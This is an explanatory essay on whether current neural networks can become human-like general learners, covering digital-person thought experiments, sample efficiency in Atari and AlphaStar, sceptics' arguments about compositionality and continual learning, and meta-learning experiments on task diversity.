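# Can current neural networks generalise into human-like digital minds, and what does the answer do to AI forecasts?

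## What it would mean for a network to have a human-like mind

Today's AI systems run on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People who study the future of AI disagree about whether networks built by current methods can become general learners, as humans are. For comparison, suppose a company could run a perfect software copy of one of its best accountants. The copy could do the accounts on its first morning. If the company moved it to procurement, or to writing grant applications, it would do that job well too after a few clumsy weeks, because the original accountant would have. What would a trained network need to match this?

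A digital copy of a person would need little equipment to work. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky describes a bare virtual office with a screen, a keyboard and a web browser. He argues that a digital person inside it could answer email, write memos, join video calls and so do most remote work. Much of the economic interest comes from how easily software can be copied. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* builds on a thought experiment about the Duplicator, a machine that copies people. He argues that with such a machine, an economy that has been doubling every few decades could double every year or even every month.

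A copy of this kind is usually called a whole brain emulation, or "em". Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used perfect ems as a test case in the 2023 dialogue that Habryka published as *AI Timelines*. Ege Erdil, the participant who expected advanced AI to arrive latest, agreed that ems would eventually transform the economy but doubted that bigger training runs would produce anything with the same effect.

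*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) defines a brain emulation, or em, as a computer model that reproduces the chain of causes inside a brain, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Nobody can build one today. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. The em is still useful here as a standard for judging how human-like a network is, whether or not anyone ever builds one.

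Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what goes on inside it. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could write convincingly in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

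This distinction may matter little to the accountant's employer, because a network could in principle learn procurement as fast as the copy does by quite different internal means. The more worrying part of the diary example is that a network's good imitation in familiar situations can hide its failure in new ones.

### Range, learning and behaviour

"Human-like" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. A network might cover the same range of tasks as a person, learn an unfamiliar task from about as little experience as a person needs, or behave like a person, with the same preferences, turns of phrase and mistakes. The diary model behaves like its author within a narrow range, but it could not do procurement work.

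A network can also match human performance while learning very differently. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) gives the example of handwritten digits. The standard training set contains 6,000 images of each digit, and the best networks of the time, trained on sets like this, misclassified only 0.2% of test images, close to human accuracy. But a person can learn to recognise a new character from a single example, and can then draw new versions of it, split it into strokes and invent related characters.

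The dispute about digital minds is mainly about learning. With enough data and money, a developer can extend a network's range by training it on one task after another. The em is valuable because it can take on work that no one prepared it for. From here on, a "human-like digital mind" therefore means software that can learn and do the range of mental work a person can, from a comparable amount of new experience. Human-like behaviour matters too, but mostly for the narrower question of whether training on records of what people do yields a good model of people.

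Consciousness is a separate question. Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person would be conscious, and gives his reasons in Cold Takes. Even if he is wrong, he argues, digital people could still be enormously productive, so the economic argument would largely stand. Similarly, whether a trained network is conscious does not determine whether it can learn a job such as procurement.

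### How developers make a model, and what happens when people use it

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength, and the weights hold what the network has learned. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

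The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn this into a product. They begin with pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model usually learns to predict the next fragment of text. Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task.

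Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Developers may train it further on selected examples, such as a large set of medical images. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a procedure scores it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can be based on which answers people prefer, or on an automatic check when the answer can be verified, as in much of mathematics and programming.

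The most important difference between a current model and the accountant's copy is that the model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A user can spend an afternoon explaining the quirks of a firm's ledger to a model without changing any of its weights. The explanation is held only in the model's input, the text and other data it processes before each reply, which works as a kind of temporary memory. Models can adapt to what is in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. Some of this adaptation is shallow. Cotra pointed out in Habryka's dialogue that when the language model GPT-3 translated an English sentence into French after seeing a few examples, it had already learned both languages in pretraining and picked up from the examples only which task to do.

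So-called reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the same temporary memory. When the session ends, the lesson about the ledger is lost unless the harness has recorded it. The harness is the software around the model that controls what the model sees, what the system stores and which tools it can use. Bengio and colleagues call such software "scaffolding", and they distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A result obtained with a good harness reflects the whole system, and it can be hard to tell how much the model could have done alone.

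Developers do update models after release, through further training or by connecting them to databases of recent facts. This is still some way from continual learning, in which a system keeps what it learns on the job and builds on it over months and years. The accountant's copy would learn this way without any special arrangement.

### Skill, practice and transfer in one game

A game is the easiest way to explain the remaining terms. In Frostbite, released for the Atari console in 1983, the player hops between ice floes that drift left and right across the water. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to an igloo and turns the floe blue, so it no longer counts. The player also has fish to collect and birds, crabs and bears to avoid, and must get into the finished igloo before time runs out, all of which takes some planning.

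In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned 49 Atari games by reinforcement learning from the pixels on the screen. Points in one game are not comparable with points in another, so researchers convert them into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Scores are scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1, or 100%. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) reproduces the original results. In Frostbite, random play earned 65.2 points, the human 4,335 and DQN 328.3, so DQN's scaled score is (328.3 − 65.2) / (4,335 − 65.2), or about 0.06. In Breakout, a bat-and-ball game that depends on reactions, the same calculation gives (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 13.3. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, DQN scored 0 points.

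These figures are less exact than they look. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports a DQN score of only 0.02 on Frostbite in a test with different starting positions. Daley and Amato got about 0.6 from a single training run of their own faster version of DQN, and they warn that single runs vary a good deal. Networks have also improved since DQN. Several in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) beat the human reference on Frostbite, with a top score of 1.72, and later agents have beaten the human reference on every game in the Atari set.

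A high score, however, can come from any amount of practice. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and DQN was much less sample-efficient than a human. Lake and colleagues calculated that DQN had trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite, while the professional tester had practised for about two. That is almost 500 times as much experience, and the training procedure also replayed each frame about eight more times on average. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, includes a milestone that illustrates human-like efficiency, in which a system plays a randomly chosen new computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play.

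This comparison is arguably unfair to DQN, which had to learn to see from scratch, whereas the human tester had probably played some of the games before and had spent a lifetime learning that objects are solid and that falling into icy water is bad. Lake and colleagues think such prior knowledge is a large part of why people learn quickly. It is also why the definition of a human-like digital mind refers to "new experience". A network can qualify even if it has read more than any person could in a thousand lifetimes, provided it can then learn an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a person would. François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further and defines intelligence itself in terms of how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already has.

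Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. A Frostbite agent generalises a little when it handles a new arrangement of floes and birds, which differs only in detail from those it trained on. Cases that differ in kind are called out-of-distribution, though where to draw the line is often a matter of judgement.

A trained agent can fail outside its training distribution even when the new case is easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on altered Atari games after they had trained on the originals for 200 million frames each. In the altered Frostbite, the ice floes line up and stand still, and in the altered Pong, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball. Across the altered games, every type of agent lost a significant part of its score, while people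 who had practised an original game for 15 minutes or less coped well with the changes. The agents may have relied on shortcuts. In the original Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can play very well by watching the paddle, but this stops working once the paddle freezes.

The losses varied between agents. One type, which works with a list of objects instead of raw pixels, lost only about 20%, and another stayed above human level on average despite its drop. The networks were also small and each was trained on one game, so although the experiment clearly illustrates out-of-distribution failure, it is weak evidence about models with broad pretraining.

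Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on learning or performing another. Researchers can measure it by comparing an agent that has practised other games with one that starts fresh. Suppose the fresh agent needs 400 hours to reach a score of 0.5 on Frostbite. If the experienced agent needs only 100, transfer is positive. If it also needs 400, transfer is zero. If it needs 600, transfer is negative, because habits from the other games slowed its learning. DQN could not show transfer between games because DeepMind trained a new network for each one. Its results on 49 games are evidence that one learning method works on many games, but they don't show whether anything learned in one game would help with the next.

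The accountant's copy has strong positive transfer from accounts to procurement, but it is an open question whether a trained network can too. Sceptics think current networks cannot generalise that far, and that a human-like digital mind will require a new discovery, not just more data and computing power. Others expect that training on a broad enough range of material and tasks will itself produce a general learner. A third group argues that AI can have very large effects without human-like transfer, because developers can train systems directly on the work that matters most, including AI research.

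## The case that current networks cannot generalise as people do

Sceptics have two worries about replacing the accountant's copy with a network. One is that training fills a network with patterns, whereas a person has ideas they can take apart and recombine in new ways. The other is that a network needs enormous amounts of practice, and then stops learning at the point where a new employee would start. A sceptic can hold either worry without the other, because how quickly a network learns need not determine whether it can recombine what it has learned.

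### Recombining what is already known

Anyone who understands "the supplier owes the firm money" can also understand "the firm owes the supplier money". People can also think things they have never read or heard, for instance that nobody has ever paid an invoice on Neptune. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used these abilities to argue against neural networks. They explained both abilities by compositionality, which means that the mind builds complex thoughts out of reusable parts, and a thought's meaning depends on the parts and their arrangement. Fodor called this inner system a language of thought, although he did not mean that people think in English.

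The networks of the 1980s represented things as patterns of activity spread over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in such a network guaranteed that it would understand both sentences about the debt if it understood one. They allowed that someone might build a network that handled structured symbols, but they thought the symbols would then explain the ability and the network would merely be the hardware. An employer does not care which of the two explains the ability, so for the employer's purposes the argument works only if training fails in practice to produce the structure.

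AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a catalogue of published arguments, collects many later versions of this argument. Lake and colleagues, like the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stress models of cause and effect. The psychologist Gary Marcus stresses abstract rules and the nested structure of language, and also thinks intelligence relies on innate knowledge that networks lack. The catalogue includes work that plausibly supports pessimism even where the researchers did not draw that conclusion. As AI Impacts points out, a critic can resist this kind of argument by denying either that human-level performance requires the missing capacity or that current methods cannot produce it.

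Causal knowledge, for example, seems hard to do without. Suppose invoices go out late whenever a certain manager travels. An accountant who works out that the manager has to sign them can predict that a second signatory will solve the problem. A system that knows only that travel and lateness go together has no basis for this prediction. Defenders of networks reply that many networks do more than observe, because a game-playing agent acts and sees the result, and that written text is full of reports of what happened after somebody changed something. But acting does not always help. The Pong agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had plenty of practice at acting but may still have relied on the opponent's paddle.

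Marcus's case for abstract rules is clearest in a tiny task, copying a binary number. Imagine a simple network with four inputs and four outputs, and a training set that pairs each even number with itself, so that 0110 goes to 0110 and 1000 to 1000. After a few pairs a person will guess that the rule is "copy the input" and will copy 0111 correctly too. The network probably won't. In the simplest case, training adjusts each weight like this:

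change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (input on that connection)

Binary numbers that are even end in 0, so the input on the last connection is always 0 and the weight on it never changes. The network also learns to keep the last output at 0, since 0 is always the right answer. Given 0111, it will most likely produce 0110, and more even examples will not correct this, however many are added.

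The example shows that a network may fail to learn a rule from data that would be enough for a person, even if a programmer could make the network follow the rule by setting its weights by hand. This failure depends heavily on the network's design. A network that used the same weights for every digit would learn how to treat the last digit from the other three. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, share weights across positions in this way. They also have a mechanism called attention, which passes information between positions and makes copying fairly easy.

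These designs differ in inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the training data. Sceptics think current networks' inductive bias is too poor for human-like generalisation. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gathered evidence for this in 2017, in experiments that AI Impacts lists. They taught networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks that had learned the new verb "jump" only on its own almost always failed at "jump twice", although they could translate "twice" with other verbs. These networks were small and had no broad pretraining, and networks trained differently in later work did much better.

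A related worry is that networks are more like electronic circuits than programs. A circuit passes its input through a fixed number of steps. A program can store a value, repeat a step until the job is done, and apply one procedure to inputs of any length, which is how a child who can add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones given enough paper. A network with a fixed number of layers does a limited amount of computation for each piece of output. Reasoning models partly escape this limit because the network runs again after each step they write, with that step added to its input. Some defenders also reply that a brain has finitely many neurons, so it too is strictly a finite circuit. But a laptop is also finite, and "a machine that runs programs" describes it much better than "a circuit" because of the way its parts connect. Training determines how the parts of a network connect,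 and researchers know much less about what determines this in a brain.

Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that a network's inputs and outputs have a fixed format, that any change of architecture means training again from scratch, and that training requires a differentiable objective. Such an objective is smooth enough for an algorithm to calculate which way to adjust each weight. On this view, a network can never connect to anything its designers did not plan for, and many worthwhile goals cannot be written as a differentiable objective.

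I would not put much weight on these claims.

A fixed output format does not limit a system to a fixed range of tasks. Karnofsky's digital person has only a screen, a keyboard and a browser, and a model that writes text can write commands for its harness to carry out. Developers have also added image inputs to trained language models without retraining the language part from scratch. Reinforcement learning needs only a score as its objective. One of Sublime's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives AlphaStar's basic reward as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The algorithm has to differentiate the network's action probabilities, but not the rules of StarCraft.

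Sublime also gives a mathematical argument that networks could not improve without limit by training against each other. Let *L* measure how far a trained system's competence extends beyond its training examples, so that *L* is zero for a system that handles only those examples. Sublime assumes that for a fixed architecture and problem, *L* approaches zero as the number of examples grows, so each round of training adds less until progress stops. But *L* would also fall to zero if the examples covered the whole problem, because there would be nothing left to generalise to. The assumption therefore implies that progress stops, but not at what level. AlphaGo Zero, another of Sublime's examples, played Go against itself for 40 days and ended up stronger than any human player, so in Go the limit is well above human level.

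### Why better text prediction might not be enough

A common argument for the opposite view is that a system that could continue any text perfectly could also answer questions, since an answer is one way to continue a question. Language models get steadily better at prediction as developers add data, computing power and weights. If this trend continues past human level, proponents expect human-level intelligence to come with it.

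The argument fails in this form because matching people at prediction is evidently not enough. GPT-3 and even its predecessors were better than people at guessing the next word of a text, but far worse at answering questions. A defender could instead claim that much better prediction would be enough, or that a network which predicts well enough must develop internal mechanisms for reasoning and planning, which developers could then put to other uses.

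Much better prediction is not enough to rely on, because even a very simple method would eventually achieve it. With enough data and storage, a table that listed every passage in its training data alongside the word that most often came next would predict as well as this kind of prediction allows. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible 20-word passages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The important question is therefore how much a network gains from a feasible amount of data and computing power. Improvement with more data is not enough by itself to settle this, because the table would improve too.

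The history of chess casts doubt on the claim about internal machinery. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching, although many people had expected that a program would need abstract strategic ideas, such as control of the centre, to beat the best human players. Sublime reports that it examined 200 million positions a second. Its method did not work for Go, which has far too many possible continuations to search that way, and DeepMind needed neural networks to guide the search. A program may therefore succeed at a task without the abilities that people use for it, and its method can fail on a larger version of the problem. A language model might similarly predict text with a huge collection of shallow rules of thumb.

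Defenders answer that text contains a great deal of reasoning, and that reasoning is probably the most compact way to predict it. Sceptics respond that training need not find the most compact solution. They point to experiments in which networks pretrained on sentences with shuffled words still did well on many language tests, which suggests that those tests require less understanding of grammar than they appear to. Defenders can fairly reply that arithmetic still helps to predict shuffled text. Someone guessing the missing number in the scrambled sum "= 20 30 +" should consider 50, 10 and −10, which requires knowing how to add and subtract.

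Particular failures are also hard to interpret. GPT-3 could play passable chess but could not solve a maze with about five locations when a user described it in words, which looks as if it had memorised chess without any general ability to search. But most people who play chess could not fold a protein from a written description of the rules, and this does not show that they have only memorised chess. A sceptic can answer that a person could work through a small version of the protein problem step by step. Current models can also write out steps, so it is reasonable to test whether they can do the same, but results from GPT-3 are no substitute for that test.

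Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has a different objection to relying on text. He argues that people and animals learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching it and acting in it, and that little of this knowledge is written down. He proposes another kind of neural network, which learns to predict abstract features of what it will see next. LeCun is therefore sceptical of language models but, unlike Fodor, optimistic about neural networks.

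A general reply to many of these arguments is to ask whether they would also "prove" that humans are not intelligent. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting, gathering and life in small groups, yet people now run companies and prove theorems, so the narrowness of next-word prediction is no objection by itself. But evolution also put wolves and chimpanzees under pressure to find food and mates, and they did not develop such broad abilities. The human case therefore shows that a narrow objective can produce a general learner, but not that it usually does. Whether it does presumably depends on the learner's inductive bias.

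### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

The second worry does not depend on what is inside the network. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which he proposed in 2019, takes into account what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the test was from the training. His full definition uses the lengths of computer programs, averages over many tasks and gives more weight to some tasks than to others. For one task at one level of skill, a simplified version is:

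efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two learners reach the same score on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 10, in arbitrary units. One began with 8 units of relevant knowledge and needed 2 units of experience, so its efficiency is 10 / (8 + 2) = 1. The other began with none and needed 1,000 units of experience, so its efficiency is 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. A test of skill alone would rate them equally. Chollet argues that a developer can give a system skill by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited practice, and that a system that got its skill this way may fail at the next task.

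People can reasonably disagree about how much prior knowledge to enter in the formula. If evolution and childhood gave the first learner 998 units of relevant knowledge rather than 8, the two learners score the same. Nobody knows how to measure a person's prior knowledge in these units, and the program lengths in the full definition cannot in general be computed. This report's definition of a human-like digital mind avoids the problem by counting only new experience. It is therefore more lenient than Chollet's towards a network with vast pretraining, and probably closer to what an employer wants to know.

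### How much practice did AlphaStar need?

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 forum essay first published as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", bases a forecast on the point about efficiency. It argues that general intelligence requires fast learning and that current systems learn extremely slowly, so it gives AGI less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving by the end of 2032. Its main example is AlphaStar, which it says had 60,000 years of play against itself. The essay compares this with a professional who has played for two-thirds of every day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years of practice. The ratio is roughly 2,600, which the essay rounds down to "more than 2,500x".

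The training details that Vinyals and colleagues give point to a smaller total. For each agent, the training system processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, and the agent waited on average 370 milliseconds of game time between observations. This allows a rough calculation:

50,000 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps

1.9 × 10¹¹ × 0.37 seconds ≈ 2,200 years

The system replayed its data twice, so its distinct experience may be only half of this, or about 1,100 years. DeepMind trained 12 agents together in what it called a league, which brings the total to between 13,000 and 27,000 years. In an earlier version, described in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each agent played for up to 200 years, but that version played only one of the game's three races, on one map.

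The ratio also depends on how much practice the human is assumed to have. The essay uses a deliberately generous figure of 16 hours of StarCraft a day from birth, which is more than anyone plays. For illustration, the last column below assumes 10,000 hours of practice, or about 1.1 years of continuous play.

| AlphaStar's experience | Years of play | Ratio to 23 years | Ratio to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
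| Early version, one agent | up to 200 | up to 9 | up to 175 |
| Final version, one agent | 1,100–2,200 | 50–100 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Final version, whole league | 13,000–27,000 | 600–1,200 | 11,000–24,000 |
| The essay's figure | 60,000 | 2,600 | 53,000 |

The figure for one agent seems the fairest to compare with one person's practice, since human players do not count their opponents' training as their own. With that figure, the ratio of 2,500 is much too high under the essay's own assumption about people, but a ratio in the thousands is plausible under a more realistic one. The conclusion that AlphaStar learned far more slowly than people still holds, although the exact ratio is not very reliable.

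These totals also leave out what AlphaStar learned from human play. Before any reinforcement learning, it learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes per game. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. In shorter tests on a single map, the best agent trained with human data reached a rating of 1,540. An agent trained without human data reached only 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. People also learn by watching others, but much of AlphaStar's skill came from a large stock of examples that does not exist for most jobs.

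The essay adds that AlphaStar could not adapt to its opponents, and that some top players believed they had learned to beat it by playing it repeatedly. The evidence that they had is anecdotal. Vinyals and colleagues hid AlphaStar's identity from its opponents and acknowledge that their tests did not directly measure how well it would hold up against repeated play. DeepMind reports that the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost 5–0 to AlphaStar and later won an exhibition game, but against a different prototype with only seven days of training, so his victory may owe little to what he had learned. AlphaStar's weights were certainly fixed, however, so an opponent who found a weakness could keep exploiting it.

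### Slow learning as a cost and as a symptom

The inefficiency of networks may only mean that they need more practice than people. If practice is easy to supply, a network that needs a thousand times as much can have it. The AlphaStar team, for example, ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent. But the inefficiency may instead be a sign that networks lack whatever lets people both learn quickly and have new ideas. In that case, more practice would improve the skills in the training set without fixing the underlying deficiency.

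*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that scaling would require more data and electricity than are available. Psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons, and most important negotiations take place behind closed doors, so the data for a thousandfold increase in experience does not exist. Conditions also change, so a procurement officer who needed a thousand past examples of every new supply problem would always be too late. The essay also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that increasing the reinforcement learning of language models by the same factor as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

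The argument from missing data is the more persuasive of the two. Ord's calculation, if correct, rules out one way of continuing one trend, but nobody knows how much computing power AGI would need, and better algorithms can reduce the amount. One commenter under the essay made both points and objected to the essay's near-certainty, while agreeing that AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. Missing data is harder to get around, unless a model can use what it has learned elsewhere to learn from a few examples.

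That possibility is also the main weakness of the comparison with AlphaStar, which, like DQN, started from scratch. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about contracts, suppliers and fraud before it starts work in procurement. Its pretraining was extremely inefficient by human standards, but this does not determine how much new experience it will need on the job, and that amount has to be measured.

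The essay supports its view that the problem is a symptom by claiming that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, despite having absorbed most of the written record. This claim was already doubtful when the essay appeared in November 2025. Six months earlier, Google DeepMind had presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It had found a new and faster way to multiply certain small matrices. AlphaEvolve relied heavily on the tests, so it is not a clear case of human-like insight, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea.

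### Learning that stops when training stops

In 2025 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he regarded as a fundamental problem. Andrej Karpathy, another former OpenAI researcher, told Patel the same year that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work properly as colleagues, partly because nobody can tell a model something and expect it to remember.

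Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes. He initially expected a sudden jump in the value of AI once somebody solved continual learning. By December 2025 he expected gradual progress, with early versions arriving soon and human-level learning on the job perhaps five to ten years later.

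Developers cannot fix this simply by leaving training switched on, because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones. This happens because a network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Suppose a network had a single weight, and bookkeeping worked best when it was 1 and procurement when it was 3. Training on procurement alone would move the weight to 3 and ruin the bookkeeping. A real network has billions of weights, and training can often find settings that suit both tasks, but only if it keeps including examples of both. An accountant who spends a month in procurement does not usually forget how to do accounts, although people do forget things too, as defenders of networks point out.

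The simplest remedy is to let the system take notes. A harness can save a file about the quirks of the firm's ledger and put it in the model's input the next morning. For facts and explicit instructions, this may be all the employer needs. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the saxophone, Patel's example. A longer input also helps, because a model that can take in weeks of work at once has less need to remember it. But the input eventually fills up, and the system then has to summarise or discard some of it, possibly before it is clear what will matter.

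Other methods change the weights during use:

- In Titans, a design by Google researchers, a small memory network adjusts its own weights as the model reads, and surprising material causes larger changes.
- SEAL, which MIT researchers presented in 2025, has a language model write its own training examples from new material and then trains the model on them. The researchers found that the model began to forget earlier material after repeated updates.
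- Researchers at Meta reduced forgetting by changing only those memory entries that the new material used much more than ordinary text does. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts destroyed most of their model's accuracy on older questions, while the selective method preserved most of it.
- Around the start of 2026, a group that included researchers from Stanford and Nvidia described a model that goes on training on a long text as it reads, so that the gist moves into its weights. It was worse than ordinary attention at recalling exact details.

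These results make it hard to maintain that networks cannot learn after training, but they are much weaker evidence that a network can learn as an employee does. In most of the experiments, the network absorbed a text or a set of facts, whereas the accountant's copy would spend months finding out which suppliers exaggerate and which colleagues to ask, and would get better at procurement as a result. Continual learning and sample efficiency are also separate problems, and solving one would not automatically solve the other. A system might update its weights well and still need a thousand examples for each lesson.

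### What would count against the sceptics

Experiments cannot test some of the sceptics' premises, though they can test the ones below. The lookup-table objection is a point of logic, so it will remain valid however good language models become. Chollet's definition is a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence", so evidence can make it more or less useful but cannot refute it. The same is largely true of Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a network that reliably recombined ideas would only be the hardware for a symbolic system.

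| Premise | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Current training does not produce reusable parts | A network learns invented words or operations from a few examples, then combines them correctly with what it already knew, in tests written after its training |
| Networks learn correlations in place of causes | A network reliably predicts the effects of new interventions in settings where the familiar correlations would mislead it |
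| Networks need far more new experience than people | A pretrained network matches human beginners on many unfamiliar jobs after a similar amount of instruction and practice |
| More training adds skills without improving generalisation | As training becomes broader, networks need less and less new experience to learn tasks unlike any in the training set |
| Networks cannot go on learning in use | A system gets better at one job over several months, without retraining by its developer, and keeps its older skills |

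Such tests are difficult because it is hard to know what a network's training data contained. Developers do not usually publish that data, and if it covers much of the internet, it may include something similar to almost any task a researcher can think of. Testers can invent new material, as Lake and Baroni did with their commands, but results on a task simple enough to control may be weak evidence of how a network would handle procurement.

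## The case that broad training produces general learners

The networks that failed at "jump twice" had trained on commands in which each word always meant the same thing. They could do well by memorising what "walk" and "twice" meant, and they got almost no practice at learning new words. People who expect broad training to produce a general learner would keep the network and change the training exercises. "Walk" might mean one thing in the first exercise and something else in the second, and each exercise would include a few examples showing what its words mean. Memorising meanings would then be useless, and the network could only improve by getting better at working them out from the examples.

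The strongest version of the view extends this from words to tasks in general. If a network trains on enough kinds of tasks, and each task requires some learning on the spot, then being a good learner is the most efficient way to do well on all of them. On this view, training can supply a better inductive bias even if the sceptics are right that an untrained network has a poor one, and nobody first has to discover how people generalise.

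### How training can reward a way of learning

Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. A round of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task at random, such as a made-up vocabulary or an unknown formula.
2. It puts a few worked examples of the task into the network's input, followed by a new question.
3. The network answers, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.
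4. The program discards the task and picks another.

The network's weights change slowly, over thousands or millions of tasks. Within any one task, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts through in-context learning. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the reinforcement-learning version as giving the network a "prior" over tasks, meaning an expectation of what a new task will be like, built up from earlier ones.

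In a simple case, each task is to multiply the input by a hidden number. If that number is 3, the examples might be 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the right answer for 4 is 12. In the next task the number might be −1, and the right answer for 4 is −4. No fixed answer works for both tasks, so the network has to use the examples.

The network could still use the examples in a way that does not generalise. If the only multipliers in training are 1 and −1, it could store both and choose whichever fits the examples better. Suppose a new task has a multiplier of 2, with the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. The stored multiplier 1 misses these by 1 and 2, while −1 misses them by 3 and 6. The network therefore chooses 1 and answers 4 for an input of 4, when the right answer is 8.

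Or the network could estimate the multiplier afresh. A standard method, ridge regression, does it like this:

estimated multiplier = (sum of input × output) / (sum of squared inputs + 0.25)

(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1 + 4 + 0.25) = 10 / 5.25 ≈ 1.9

The answer for an input of 4 is then about 7.6. It is slightly below 8 because the 0.25, which allows for noise in the examples, pulls the estimate towards zero. For the same reason, the lookup method is a little more accurate than ridge regression on the two multipliers used in training, so a network that only minimised its training error would learn the lookup method.

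### How many different tasks a network needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of this example in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task had eight hidden multipliers instead of one, and the network saw up to 16 noisy examples before its last answer. They trained small transformers on different numbers of tasks, up to about a million, and checked whether each network's predictions were closer to those of the lookup method or of ridge regression.

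With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the lookup, doing as well as possible on the tasks they had trained on and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they gradually behaved more like ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more practice on the same tasks eventually made a network behave more like the lookup again, while above it, more practice brought the network closer to ridge regression.

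This result is surprising because the lookup has the lowest possible training error however many tasks there are. Above the threshold, the networks learned a method that had slightly higher training error but did much better on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training inherently favours simpler solutions, but they did not establish the cause.

The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It roughly doubled each time the number of hidden multipliers doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 multipliers to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, whereas the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. If anything similar holds for office work, developers might need many different tasks, but not an impossible number.

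More data of the same kind did not make up for a lack of variety, and below the threshold it made the networks worse at new tasks. *Transformer-based In-Context Score Operator Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly concludes that extra data within each task cannot make up for too few tasks, in networks that learn to generate samples resembling the examples in their input. These networks generalised modestly beyond their training tasks on simulated fluid flow, but struggled with sketches and photographs of food. The shift from memorising to generalising seems robust in simple settings, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it consistently across several of them.

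But the "new" tasks in these experiments were the same kind as the training tasks. Every task that Raventós and colleagues set, in training or in testing, was a weighted sum with multipliers drawn from the same bell curve.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, made the test harder by leaving part of the range out of training. They treated ten hidden multipliers as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each network only on directions within a certain angle of a chosen direction, then tested it on all the others. When the angle was less than about 120°, a network did well only inside its training region, but above that it did about equally well everywhere, even on directions almost opposite the region's centre.

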